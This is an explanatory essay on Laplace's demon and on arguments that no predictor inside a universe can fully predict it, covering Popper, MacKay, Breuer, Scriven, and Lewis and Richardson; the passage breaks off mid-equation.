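# Laplace's demon and the limits on prediction from inside the universe

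## Laplace's perfect predictor and what it would take to refute it

Laplace's demon is an imagined intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every body at one moment, and calculates from these the whole past and future of the universe. The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace described it in 1814, in an essay translated into English as *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902). He called it "an intelligence", and later writers called it a demon. It is now commonly used to illustrate determinism, the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time.

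Since 1950, several philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have argued that no such predictor could exist inside the universe it predicts, even if that universe is fully deterministic. Their arguments rest on quite different assumptions, and some refute much more than others. Judging them requires knowing what Laplace claimed, which is less than people often attribute to him.

### Why the demon appears in a book on probability

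Laplace developed the essay from a 1795 lecture and meant it as a non-mathematical account of his technical treatise on probability. Near the beginning he had to explain why anyone needs a theory of chance if, as he believed, nothing happens by chance. Every event, he wrote, follows from the laws of nature as necessarily as the revolutions of the sun. A molecule of air follows a path as definite as a planet's, and the only difference comes from our ignorance. Probability measures that ignorance and the partial knowledge that goes with it.

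Laplace's example uses three urns, A, B and C. One holds only black balls and the other two hold only white ones. Someone who knows only this should assign a probability of one third to drawing a black ball from C. Someone who also knows that A holds white balls should say one half, and someone who knows that both A and B hold white balls can be certain that the ball will be black. The contents of C are the same in each case, and the probabilities differ only because the people have different information.

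The demon is the limiting case, an intellect with no ignorance, for which "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes". Laplace thought astronomy gave human beings a faint idea of such an intelligence. He recalled how Edmond Halley had recognised one comet in the sightings of 1531, 1607 and 1682 and predicted its next return for late 1758 or early 1759, and how Alexis Clairaut had then calculated the effect of Jupiter and Saturn on its path. But the human mind, he added, "will always remain infinitely removed" from this intelligence. So he did not expect anyone to build or become the demon. He did not say whether it would be inside or outside the universe.

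### Older demons, and what Laplace's determinism rested on

The idea was old by then. In *On Divination*, written about 44 BC, Cicero has his brother Quintus argue for the Stoic view that a man who could discern the links between all causes would never predict wrongly. Quintus concedes that only a god could know so much, but says the future is already there to be known, because time unfolds like a cable unwinding and creates nothing new. (Cicero himself argues against divination in the second book.) Laplace's 1814 essay cites Cicero at length, as Eric-Jan Wagenmakers notes in *Laplace's Demon*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. Wagenmakers considers the unusual part of Laplace's version to be its claim that the intelligence could recover the past as well as foresee the future.

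Marij van Strien's *Continuity, Causality and Determinism in Mathematical Physics* (2014) identifies variants of the idea closer to Laplace's time in Maupertuis, Boscovich, Condorcet, d'Holbach and an undated fragment among Diderot's papers. Leibniz had argued in 1702 that if the world consisted of a finite number of atoms obeying mechanical laws, a finite mind could in principle foresee everything that would happen in a given period. He thought the world was not like that, so the task needed an infinite mind. D'Holbach (1770) imagined a geometrician who could show why each molecule in a whirlwind of dust moves exactly as it does, and extended the thought to every word and passion in a political revolution. Laplace himself had stated the idea in a 1773 lecture, without mentioning forces or calculation.

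Van Strien argues that Laplace cannot have derived the determinism of his 1814 passage from the principle that Newton's equations of motion have exactly one solution once the positions and velocities of all the bodies are given. Laplace does not list velocities among the demon's data. The theorem that such equations have unique solutions came later, with Cauchy in the 1820s and Lipschitz in 1876, and holds only if the force does not vary too steeply from place to place.

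Siméon Denis Poisson, a former student of Laplace, had already published cases in 1806 where the equation of motion does not fix what a body will do. In a case of the kind he discussed, a body starts at rest at a point, and its acceleration at distance *x* from that point is √*x*, in suitable units. One solution has the body stay there for ever. But the body can also sit still until an arbitrary time *T* and then move off according to *x* = (*t* − *T*)⁴/144, since its acceleration is then (*t* − *T*)²/12, which equals √*x*. The equation does not determine *T*. Poisson chose the solution in which the body stays put, because the force at the starting point is zero, but the equation does not require that choice.

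Laplace does offer a philosophical principle, that nothing comes to be without a cause that produces it, which he calls the principle of sufficient reason, after Leibniz. Van Strien fills in the rest of the argument from Condorcet and from the *Encyclopédie* of Diderot and d'Alembert, where the same principle supports the law of continuity, the rule that nature makes no jumps. If the world could jump from one state to another, nothing in the earlier state would explain why it reached that state rather than a different one. So each state must lead continuously to the next, and anyone who fully understood the present could work out both the past and the future. Laplace does not spell out the part about continuity, but this reconstruction explains why he felt entitled to a conclusion that the mathematics of 1814 could not prove. Van Strien's later article *Was physics ever deterministic?* (2021)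 adds that eighteenth- and nineteenth-century physicists never came close to accounting for all phenomena with deterministic equations. Laplace assumed determinism, and most modern arguments against a predictor inside the universe start from the same assumption.

### Determinism without predictability

Laplace's passage combines determinism and predictability, which philosophers now distinguish. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the philosopher Carl Hoefer calls a world deterministic if and only if the way things are at a time *t* fixes, as a matter of natural law, the way things go thereafter. This definition involves no predictor. In 1982 Karl Popper defined determinism in terms of predictability, which Hoefer regards as a mistake or, at best, a vivid manner of speaking. A deterministic world may be unpredictable for every finite agent in it, and parts of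 an indeterministic world may be very predictable. For example, nobody can forecast when a given radioactive atom will decay, but half of any large sample reliably decays in one half-life.

The logician John Longley (2006), in *On the calculating power of Laplace's demon*, puts the same point in symbols. What he calls metaphysical determinism is the statement

∀*s* ∃!*h* : *h*(*t*₀) = *s*

which reads: for every possible starting state *s* there is exactly one history *h*, among those the laws allow, that is in state *s* at the starting time *t*₀. The formula concerns states and histories, and it can be true whether or not anyone is able to work out *h*. Predictability is the further claim that some method leads from *s* to facts about *h*. Theorems against embedded predictors (predictors that are physical parts of the universe they predict) attack this further claim, and a believer in determinism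 can accept every one of them.

Hoefer goes further and states as established that no intelligence embedded in the world, not even an infinite one, can have the computing power to predict the actual future of a world remotely like ours. How much of this strong claim is true depends on what one asks the predictor to do.

### What the demon needs

Laplace's intelligence has to have four things, of which he mentions three.

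- It needs the laws of nature, in a form much simpler than the history they govern. Longley repeats a warning of Bertrand Russell's here: if a complete record of everything that ever happens could count as a law, every universe would be deterministic, trivially.
- It needs the complete state of the world at one moment. Hoefer observes that a month's forecast for the Earth requires the state of everything within one light-month, because light from that far away can arrive in time to matter, and a forecast of the entire future requires the state of all space. The philosopher Jenann Ismael adds that the description must end with "and nothing else", to exclude anything left out that might interfere.
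- It needs enough computation to get from the data to the answer. A prediction, moreover, has to be ready before the event. Longley asks what kinds of analysis the demon may perform, and in particular whether it may carry out infinitely many steps; if positions are real numbers with endless decimals, a finite machine cannot even read in its data.
- It needs a position from which observing, calculating and announcing the result disturb nothing that it is predicting. Laplace does not mention this, perhaps because an intellect outside the universe has such a position for free.

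A predictor inside the universe can, at least in principle, meet the requirement about laws. It has trouble with the other three because its memory, computing hardware and announcements are all part of the world whose state it must know.

### Which claim a theorem refutes

If a theorem shows that a certain predictor must fail, whether it also shows that Laplace was wrong depends on what it requires of the predictor. That requirement can be stronger or weaker in four ways.

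The predictor may be embedded in the universe or external to it. An external predictor does not affect the universe, and hardly any of the impossibility results apply to it. Laplace's passage is compatible with an external predictor, so a proof about machines made of atoms does not contradict it.

Laplace's predictor may have to answer every question correctly or only most of them. One guaranteed mistake is enough to refute a claim to answer every question. But a predictor that fails on one question in a billion would still be more useful than any existing forecasting tool, and a proof that it must fail on one question doesn't show that it fails on any others.

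A predictor may be required to give certain answers or allowed to give probabilities. A 60% forecast is not false just because the event fails to happen, so the usual test is calibration, which requires that events forecast at 60% happen about 60% of the time. This is a much weaker standard than the demon meets, and a forecaster can meet it without being useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Results about probabilistic answers therefore also need to be checked for how informative the answers are.

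Finally, the predictor may disclose its prediction to the people or machines concerned, or keep it secret. Cicero saw a problem with disclosure. He argued that if heeding the omens could have saved the Roman fleets lost in the First Punic War, then fate had not settled their loss, and if fate had settled it, the warning was useless. His target was soothsayers, but anyone who announces a forecast to those who can act on it faces a version of the same difficulty. It becomes acute with a counterpredictive device, a machine that takes in a prediction of its behaviour and does the opposite. Keeping the prediction secret avoids most of the difficulty, but a predictor inside the universe can still affect what it predicts through the heat it gives off and the gravity it exerts.

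### The diagonal argument

Many of the impossibility proofs use the same argument, which the mathematician Georg Cantor made famous in 1891. For example, four answerers, P1 to P4, each answer the same four yes/no questions.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| P2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| P3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| P4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
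| Flipped diagonal | no | yes | no | yes |

The bottom row comes from reading down the diagonal (yes, no, yes, no) and reversing each entry. It differs from P1's row at Q1, from P2's row at Q2, and so on, so it cannot be any of the rows above it. P4's row matches it in three places but differs at Q4. The same construction produces a missing row for a list of any length, including an infinite one, provided that each answerer has its own question.

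This fact about tables limits prediction only if the flipped row is the *true* row, meaning that the correct answer to Q1 is the opposite of P1's answer, and likewise for the others. Nothing makes this so for questions about eclipses, because the moon does not respond to P1. To turn the diagonal argument into a limit on predictors, we have to find or build a question whose correct answer depends on the predictor's answer, and most of the work in the physical versions goes into showing that the universe contains such questions. The argument also guarantees only one mistake per predictor, so P2 is wrong about Q2 but may be right about everything else.

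### The halting theorem

Alan Turing's halting theorem of 1936 supplies such questions for computers. Suppose a program H could read the text of any program and any input, and always print correctly whether that program would eventually stop on that input or run for ever. We could then easily write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input, and does the opposite, looping for ever if H prints "stops" and stopping if H prints "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H prints about it, so H is wrong and no such H can exist. In the table, the programs are the rows, their texts are the columns, and D is the flipped diagonal.

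D contains no randomness, and each step fixes the next, so it shows that a system can be deterministic without being predictable in general. The halting problem is undecidable in the sense that no single algorithm answers it for every program, though people often prove that a particular program does or does not stop. The theorem also concerns computers with unlimited memory. A machine with only *N* possible configurations must either stop within *N* steps or return to an earlier configuration and then repeat itself forever. A bigger machine can therefore settle the question by running a copy for *N* steps. Turing's theorem thus does not settle whether a physical predictor is possible in a finite universe, and the question becomes whether there is room for the bigger machine.

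### Chance and chaos

Two better-known reasons why nobody can do what the demon does are quantum chance and chaos. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the complete state of a system fixes only the probabilities of measurement results, though, as Longley points out, other interpretations involve no such indeterminism. In chaotic systems, small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Chaos limits all human forecasters because their data are never exact, but it would not limit an intellect with exact data and unlimited computing power. The theorems about embedded predictors hold even in a deterministic classical universe where small errors stay small. Most of them start from the fact that the predictor's own memory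 and answers are among the things it has to predict.

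## A machine that tries to predict or measure itself

The argument that a predictor must fail when it is one of the things it predicts goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. According to the Online Archive of California's catalogue of his papers, he read an early version to the British Society for the History of Science on 15 November 1948. He published the full version in two parts in 1950 as *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*. Popper thought that even a classical world contains events that no machine inside it could predict. He therefore saw much less contrast between classical and quantum physics than most physicists of the time, who took classical physics to be deterministic and quantum physics not to be.

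Popper argued against what he called "scientific" determinism, which he defined by prediction. Izolda Takács (2025), in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, quotes his 1950 definition, which requires every physical event to have a possible predictor, a physical system that reproduces the event by first reproducing an earlier state. Popper asked whether such a machine could predict its own future, and found a physical obstacle and a logical one.

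### The physical obstacle

Suppose a calculating machine has to print, by noon, a complete description of the state it will be in at one o'clock. To do this, it needs a complete description of its state at some earlier moment, say eleven. That description has to go into the machine's memory, no matter who takes the measurement. Storing it changes the memory, so the description no longer matches the machine's current state. A new measurement would include the changed memory, but its result would also have to be stored, which would change the memory again.

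A machine's complete description of itself also has to include that description. If the machine's memory has a thousand cells with one digit in each, a digit-by-digit list of the memory's contents fills all of them and leaves none for the program or the calculation. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has a similar problem, because after a year of writing his autobiography he has covered only the first day of his life.

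A machine may still have to predict itself when it tries to predict something else. According to Takács, Popper pointed out that once another system acquires information about the predictor, that system's behaviour depends on the predictor's. The two then form one system, so the predictor has to predict itself to predict the other.

These difficulties are serious, but they do not amount to a proof. A machine does not need to list its state digit by digit if that state has a short description, as a memory full of zeros does. A short program can also contain its own text. If the machine loads data according to a fixed rule, it can calculate how loading the data will change it. Time is a harder problem. If two identical machines start calculating at the same moment what the other will print, they finish together, so neither has predicted anything. A machine that simulates itself step by step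 has the same problem, and it can work out its future in advance only if its behaviour has some regularity that allows a shortcut.

### The logical obstacle

Popper based his second argument on Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, in which a mechanical test can decide whether something is a proof. If such a system is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, some true statements cannot be proved in it. A machine that deduces its predictions from laws and data is a system of this kind.

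A simplified version shows how the argument works. Let M be a machine that prints statements about the future, and suppose that it prints only true ones. Let G be the statement "M will never print G". If M printed G, G would be false, and M prints no falsehoods. So M never prints G, which makes G true. G is therefore a correct statement about M's future that M will never make, no matter how much M's designers tell it about itself or how fast it runs. (Gödel's technical achievement was to build statements that refer to themselves in this way out of ordinary arithmetic.)

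This argument holds however good the hardware is, but it rules out very little. A second machine can easily print G. The argument also leaves open that M can predict everything else about its own future, and hardly anyone would want to ask M about G.

Neither obstacle prevents a machine from making coarse predictions about itself. A laptop predicts its own future when it estimates at two o'clock that its battery will run out at ten past four, and a good estimate allows for the power that the estimating program uses. The estimate can be right because the battery level depends only on the combined effect of millions of details, and one more small calculation hardly changes that total. The laptop could not predict the contents of every one of its memory cells at ten past four.

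Popper drew a much larger conclusion from the failure of self-prediction. On Takács's reading, he took it to show that the universe as a whole is indeterministic, and that classical mechanics contains an indeterminacy essentially similar to the quantum kind. This follows only if determinism means predictability, and Hoefer regards equating the two as a mistake, as noted in the previous section. Popper equated them because he held that Werner Heisenberg's quantum argument against determinism depends on the unstated assumption that determinism entails predictability from within. Anyone who accepts Heisenberg's inference from unpredictability to indeterminism should therefore accept Popper's too, but a determinist can reject both.

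### What *The Open Universe* changed

Popper returned to the subject in *The Open Universe* (1982), a volume of the postscript to his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He now separated "scientific" determinism, which requires that the future be predictable from within the system, from metaphysical determinism, which holds only that the future is fixed. He argued that the impossibility of self-prediction refutes the scientific doctrine, and he gave separate reasons for rejecting the metaphysical one.

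In *The Open Universe*, Popper also set a requirement he called accountability, which is that someone who wants a forecast of a given precision must be able to work out in advance how precisely to measure the present. According to the London Review of Books' review, he used a result of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard to argue that there is no general way to do this, since a vanishingly small difference at the start can lead to an indefinitely large one later. The reviewer remarks that Popper would today probably have cited chaos, which is no obstacle to an intellect with exact data.

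The self-prediction argument now supported a claim about science, which *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) summarises as the impossibility of completely predicting the growth of knowledge from within the world. Suppose physicists could fully predict today a theory that they will first think of in ten years. The prediction would have to state the theory, so they would have it today and not in ten years. The argument applies to the content of a discovery. People can still predict that somebody will find a vaccine within two years, which is the kind of forecast that governments and investors use.

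### A forecast that its subject would be wrong to believe

*Popper on Determinism* notes that Popper thought his case against determinism was crucial to defending human freedom and the rationality of science. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, instead argued from about 1960 that a person's choice can be open to her in an important sense even if her brain is a machine. He set out the argument at length in a 1967 Cambridge lecture.

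MacKay supposed that the brain works as mechanically as a clock, and that scientists can collect all the relevant facts about Ann's brain without disturbing it. Their computer calculates that she will order tea. MacKay then asked whether Ann herself would be right to believe this. If the brain is a machine, any change in what Ann believes is a change in her brain. The computer analysed her brain in a state where she had no belief about the forecast. If she came to believe it, her brain would be in a different state, and nothing guarantees that the forecast would still apply. The scientists can therefore be right to believe the forecast even though Ann would be wrong to believe it.

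Whether this happens depends on the person. Here are three people who would all order tea if nobody told them anything.

| | Told nothing | Believes the forecast "tea" | Believes the forecast "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | tea | tea | tea |
| Beth | tea | coffee | coffee |
| Cath | tea | coffee | tea |

Ann would be right to believe that she will order tea, so her choice poses no problem for the determinist. The scientists correctly forecast Beth's order, but she would be wrong if she believed their forecast. If she instead believed that she would order coffee, she would be right. Any forecast that Cath believed would turn out false. She is the chooser whom the philosopher Michael Scriven described in 1965, who sets out to defeat any prediction. MacKay's argument does not need her, since it also applies to Beth, who has no wish to prove anyone wrong and may simply like a change.

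The argument is stronger when the forecast is a complete description of Ann's brain, because it must then include whether she believes it. If it describes her brain without that belief, she would be wrong to believe it. If it describes her brain with that belief, it is false until she believes it, so she makes no mistake by rejecting it. Either way, she does not have to accept the description to avoid error. Still, the scientists can write their forecast down, seal it in an envelope and find afterwards that it was correct. MacKay showed that Ann cannot always share their view of her future, but that future could still be fixed.

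### Takács's restatement

Takács combines Popper's argument with MacKay's. A man called Peter uses a computer with complete data about his brain and surroundings to predict his own decision, and he reads the answer from a monitor. The data *S* and the laws *L* together entail a decision *P*. Reading *P* changes Peter's brain, so Takács adds *P* to the premises, giving *S*′ = *S* ∧ *P*, and concludes that the outcome will now be a different decision, *P*′. A corrected forecast would change his brain again, so he never gets a correct forecast of his own decision.

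This step is faulty. Whatever follows from *L* and *S* still follows when a premise is added, and adding *P* changes nothing because they already entail it. To get a different outcome, *S*′ has to replace *S*. *S* describes a brain that has not read the monitor and *S*′ describes one that has, and no brain is in both states at once. If *S* is complete, it covers the monitor too, so it already settles what Peter will do after reading it. The remaining question is whether the computer can find a decision that Peter will still make once he has read the forecast. It can for someone like Ann. Takács is right that the forecast "can immediately become obsolete", but the further claim that Peter cannot predict his decision because he can always contradict the prediction assumes that he is like Cath.

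Her reply to the philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers (2010) is more useful. They argue that the trouble disappears if the predictor keeps its prediction from the agent concerned, and Takács points out that a predictor cannot keep a secret from itself. This is a good point about people but less compelling for machines, since a chess program can write its expected next move to a file that no later part of the program reads. In summarizing the case, she also claims that nobody can ever predict any deterministic system. The halting theorem does not imply this, and every correct eclipse forecast contradicts it. Her paper brings Popper's argument into a current dispute without strengthening it.

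### Breuer's theorem

Popper, MacKay and Takács all rely on what happens when a predictor uses or learns its result. Thomas Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer inside a system cannot distinguish all of the system's present states. This limit does not involve calculation or reactions to a prediction, and it holds for classical and quantum systems, whether their laws are deterministic or include chance.

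Let *W* be the set of possible states of the whole system and *O* the set of states of the observer inside it. The restriction map *r* from *W* to *O* takes each state of the whole to the state that the observer has in it. Many different states of the whole give the observer the same state, so there are two different states *w*₁ and *w*₂ with *r*(*w*₁) = *r*(*w*₂). *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that, in the classical case, this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent quantities that make up its state) than the whole.

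The observer can learn about the whole only from its own state. An inference map *i* therefore assigns to each observer state *o* the set *i*(*o*) of states of the whole that the observer concludes may be present. The theorem needs one consistency condition:

if *w* is in *i*(*o*), then *r*(*w*) = *o*

In words, an observer in state *o* must not conclude that the world is in a state where the observer is not in *o*, because that conclusion would be false whenever the observer reached it.

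To prove this, suppose the observer could identify both *w*₁ and *w*₂ exactly. Then there would be observer states *a* and *b* with *i*(*a*) = {*w*₁} and *i*(*b*) = {*w*₂}. By the consistency condition, *a* = *r*(*w*₁) and *b* = *r*(*w*₂). Since *r*(*w*₁) = *r*(*w*₂), *a* and *b* are the same state, and *i* would have to assign both {*w*₁} and {*w*₂} to it. This is impossible because *w*₁ and *w*₂ differ.

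### A world of three bits

If a world consists of three bits and the first is the observer, the world has eight possible states and the observer has two.

| Observer's state | States of the whole that share it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
| 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 |

In a three-bit world where the first bit is the observer and all eight states are possible, an observer in state 0 can rule out only the four states that begin with 1. To learn more, it has to interact with its surroundings. If the observer starts at 0 and the laws then copy the second bit into it, the possible states afterwards are 000, 001, 110 and 111. An observer in state 1 can now infer that the world is in 110 or 111, so it knows the second bit but nothing about the third. A different law might set the observer to 1 exactly when the other two bits differ. That leaves 000, 011, 101 and 110, and the observer can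 tell whether the bits differ without knowing either of them. Under any law, a one-bit observer can only divide the possible states into two groups.

The theorem assumes that something outside the observer can vary while the observer's state stays the same. If the world's history in the example had left only 000 and 111 possible, this assumption would fail, and the observer's bit would determine the state of the whole world. The assumption holds for any realistic observer, since an atom in a distant galaxy can be a little to the left or right without any difference in a brain or computer on Earth.

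The number of states that look alike to an observer inside the world grows very quickly with the size of the world. In a world of 100 bits where every combination is possible, each state of a 40-bit observer is compatible with 2⁶⁰ states of the whole, or about a billion billion. The observer may still know facts that all of these states share, such as how many of the 100 bits are 1s, if the world's laws have caused its memory to record that number. Breuer's theorem rules out complete knowledge of the present state but not knowledge of any particular fact about it, so the laptop's battery estimate is still possible.

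### Records made after the event

Breuer's theorem concerns present states, so an observer may do better by waiting and learning about past ones. Suppose the laws of the three-bit world swap the first and second bits. The observer then holds the value the second bit had a moment ago, whatever the observer's own earlier state was. This record is reliable, but it doesn't describe the present, because the second bit has since taken the observer's old value.

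This works for a part of the world, but under deterministic laws it cannot work for the whole. Two different present states must have come from different earlier states, because one earlier state cannot lead to two outcomes. An observer that cannot tell the present states apart therefore cannot tell the earlier ones apart either. If the laws also fix the past from the present, as Laplace supposed, the two present states lead to different futures, and the observer cannot tell which is coming. In such a world, Breuer's theorem, though it concerns only the present, also rules out an exact forecast of the whole by any part of it, even if the observer computes infinitely fast and keeps its forecast secret.

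Breuer drew a further corollary for quantum mechanics. Two quantum systems can have correlations that do not follow from the state of either system taken separately, as Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen described in 1935. An observer cannot measure such correlations between itself and an outside system, because doing so requires someone else to measure the observer.

### An observer that checks itself

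Breuer's proof compares an observer with something larger, so it would not apply to a system that tries to observe only itself. Sven Aerts's *Undecidable classical properties of observers* covers that case with a diagonal argument. Aerts models an observation as an interaction that leaves the observer in a state meaning "yes" or "no", and calls an observer perfect for a property if its answer is right for every state of the thing observed. He also requires that for each observer state that answers correctly about a property, another state gives the opposite answers.

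The observer now has to judge whether it is itself perfect for some property. If, in the state with the answers reversed, it correctly answers "no, I am not perfect", then the observation was perfect and the answer should have been "yes". Aerts concludes from this contradiction that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. He adds that a second observer could check the first but would face the same problem about itself. The property that the observer fails to observe perfectly is a very special one, as G was for Popper's machine, and Aerts accepts that real observers can observe many properties correctly with a high probability of success. His result also assumes that a perfect observer must be right in every possible state, which is stricter than most uses of a measuring instrument require.

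### Self-measurement in a toy physics

Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, work out such limits under specific laws of motion. They study a deterministic world of classical particles, each with a position and a momentum, in which the observer is itself a group of particles. They distinguish the observer's full state from its record, the part that carries information for the observer, such as the position of a pointer. They also vary how much is fixed about the measuring apparatus beforehand, and whether the observer is to learn an object's past state, its future state, or both at once in a measurement that gives the same result when repeated. This gives 27 cases.

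An observer with a complete record can always learn an object's exact earlier state by a swap like the one above, which erases that state from the object. But if the observer has only partial information about its apparatus and the measurement has to be repeatable, it can learn at most half of the object's variables (its position but not its momentum, for example), even though its record is its own complete state. Predicting is generally more limited than learning about the past. These limits arise because the model allows only linear interactions, and a richer physics might allow other interactions.

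The model also gives a concrete example of Popper's physical obstacle. An observer could try to remove the uncertainty caused by its own unknown momentum by measuring that momentum first. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024), an earlier study of the same toy world, shows why this fails when the record carries only half of the observer's variables and the apparatus starts in a partly unknown state. The measurement needs another particle as its instrument, and that particle's own unknown momentum disturbs the result.

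Fixing the exact state of the apparatus beforehand removes the disturbance but does not enlarge the record. In the 2026 model, an observer made of four particles, whose record consists of their positions, can then record the exact state of two other particles. It cannot record the exact state of four, so it cannot hold a complete description of itself.

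## A device that does the opposite of what is predicted

MacKay's argument depended on how a person would react to a forecast about herself, but a very simple machine raises the same difficulty. Jenann Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) describes a box with a green light and a red light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one.

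The box is easy to build. In a version that Alexandros Syrakos (2024), an engineer at the University of Cyprus, uses in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, a green button lights the red bulb and a red button lights the green one. Determinism doesn't rule out such a machine. Ismael suggests that people who suspect it does ask themselves whether anyone could write a deterministic program that reads a 0 or a 1 and prints the other digit, which any beginner could do.

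No prediction entered into the box can be right, no matter how much the predictor knows or how fast it calculates. There are only two possible predictions, and each one causes the event that makes it false. The box is still easy to predict if the prediction isn't entered. A bystander who sees somebody press the green button knows that the red bulb will light, and so does the person who pressed it.

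Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. In a deterministic world, this morning's state of the universe and the laws of nature fix which light will flash at noon. A predictor inside the universe that knew both and could calculate without limit should be able to work out the colour, yet any colour it enters will be wrong.

### Disclosing, sealing and recalculating

Suppose the prediction is due at eleven, the box flashes at noon, and it flashes green if nobody has entered anything. Whether the prediction can be right depends on what reaches the box between eleven and noon.

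| Arrangement | What reaches the box before noon | Can the prediction be right? |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor enters its prediction | The prediction | No |
| The predictor seals its prediction in an envelope until the afternoon | Nothing | Yes, if it is "green" |
| A more advanced box works out the prediction for itself | The predictor's data and method | Only if the box cannot finish the calculation by noon |

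The sealed envelope works because the prediction no longer helps cause the flash. The predictor only has to know the box's wiring and be sure that nobody else will press a button.

Sealing the envelope does not help if the box can calculate the prediction itself. This requires much more than two crossed wires, since the box must have the predictor's data and method and enough time to finish the calculation before it has to flash.

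### Scriven's chooser

The device that works out the prediction for itself first appeared as a person, in Scriven's (1965) *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. Scriven was writing about psychology, which he thought should resemble geology or geography more than Newtonian physics. He accepted that telling people what they are about to do can change what they do, but this alone did not trouble him, because a psychologist can keep a prediction secret. "Secret predictions are still predictions," he wrote; "unmakable ones are not." He wanted to describe someone whose behavior nobody could predict correctly, even in secret.

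Scriven's chooser picks rationally between two or more options and can take any of them. He also wants to prove the predictor wrong, and this matters more to him than the difference between his best and worst options. If coffee is worth 5 to him and tea is worth 3, proving the predictor wrong must be worth more than 2. He knows all the information the predictor uses and can work out what it implies about his choice before he has to make it.

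Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the chooser will order tea. The chooser has the same information, so he works out that the predictor expects tea, and he orders coffee. This contradicts the assumption. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or none.

The predictor cannot succeed by reversing its prediction, a common suggestion, because the chooser reproduces whatever prediction it ends up with, after any number of reversals, and does the opposite. Adding a second predictor helps slightly, since Scriven concedes that a chooser can defeat at most one fewer predictors than he has options. If the options are tea and coffee, and one predictor predicts tea and the other coffee, one of them must be right. But neither has any reason to be confident, and Scriven's claim is only about predictions that someone has good reason to believe.

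Scriven also considers the objection that a predictor who knew everything about him would name an act that he could not avoid. He answers with an experiment in which a predictor guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. An omniscient predictor would also have had to say left or right, so each guess has a one in two chance of matching the omniscient answer. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess matched is 1 in 1,024. Scriven has therefore almost certainly defied at least one prediction that an omniscient predictor would have made. The box shows the same thing more directly, because anyone can open it and look at the wires.

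### Two calculations that cannot both finish

The most damaging reply came a year later, when David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson (1966) pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that Scriven's proof needs both the predictor and the chooser to finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that it was not good enough, and if the chooser runs out of time, he never learns which prediction to defy. Scriven assumed that both could finish, but how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does.

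Suppose that each party simulates the other step by step, and so needs more steps than the other carries out. A predictor with 1,500 steps can finish predicting a chooser who carries out 1,000, and the chooser has to order his drink before he has reproduced the prediction. If the chooser has 2,000 steps, he can follow the predictor's calculation to the end and find that it produced no answer, so the predictor can only guess. They cannot both finish, because each would need more steps than the other.

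Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept the assumption that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations, which they call the Compatibility Premise. The premise leads to Scriven's conclusion, which they take as evidence that it is false. In a deterministic world they are right. A predictor with complete information that finished calculating without error would make a true prediction, but a chooser who also finished would make that prediction false, so they cannot both finish.

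Scriven's argument still shows that for any predictor there could be a chooser with enough computing power to escape it. But for any chooser there could also be a predictor with enough computing power to predict him, so the argument does not establish what Scriven wanted, a single chooser whom no predictor could predict. In a footnote, Lewis and Richardson compare the situation to an arms race, in which each country's need for weapons depends on how many the other has.

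Lewis and Richardson also consider a chooser who can calculate without limit and who waits to choose until he has either reproduced the prediction or found that the predictor cannot finish. No finite predictor could predict his choice. But if the chooser can be unlimited, so can the predictor, and then neither ever stops calculating. Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle, and Scriven's own chooser has a deadline.

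### Why speed does not matter to the box

The statistician I. J. Good also connected the subject with computing speed in a short 1971 paper, *Free Will and Speed of Computation*. The argument usually takes the form of a race. The predictor announces "green" while secretly expecting red. The device discovers the secret prediction and prepares to flash green, the predictor allows for this, and so on. Whoever calculates faster is ahead when the light flashes.

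In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009, in print 2010), Rummens and Cuypers argue that Good and others were wrong to think the paradox depends on speed. They fix a time for the prediction and a later time for the action, so the device always has time to react, however fast the predictor is. An infinitely fast predictor could beat a slower device if it were allowed to wait until the device had no time left to react, but Rummens and Cuypers object that this would hardly count as prediction.

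Their answer is right about a box that receives the prediction, since the box calculates nothing and needs only enough time for a current to pass through a wire. But it does not refute Lewis and Richardson, who were discussing a chooser who is told nothing. Fixing the time of the prediction does not settle whether such a chooser can reproduce it before he has to act.

### External and embedded prediction in equations

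Rummens and Cuypers want to show that the box would defeat even a perfectly equipped predictor. They assume a predictor inside the universe that can measure with infinite precision, store unlimited information and calculate to any accuracy in a finite time. Nothing physical could do this, but the assumption rules out poor data and slow hardware as causes of any remaining failure.

They write determinism as

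*U*ₜ = *f*(*U*₀)

where *U*₀ is the state of the universe at the start, *U*ₜ is its state at a later time *t*, and *f* is the function that the laws of nature supply. Let *P* be the prediction that the embedded predictor prints and *A* the action it is trying to predict, with 0 standing for green and 1 for red. Both are events in the universe, so the starting state settles both of them:

*P* = *g*(*U*₀)

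*A* = *h*(*U*₀)

An external predictor makes a prediction *P*\*, which is not an event in the universe. To be right it needs

*P*\* = *A*

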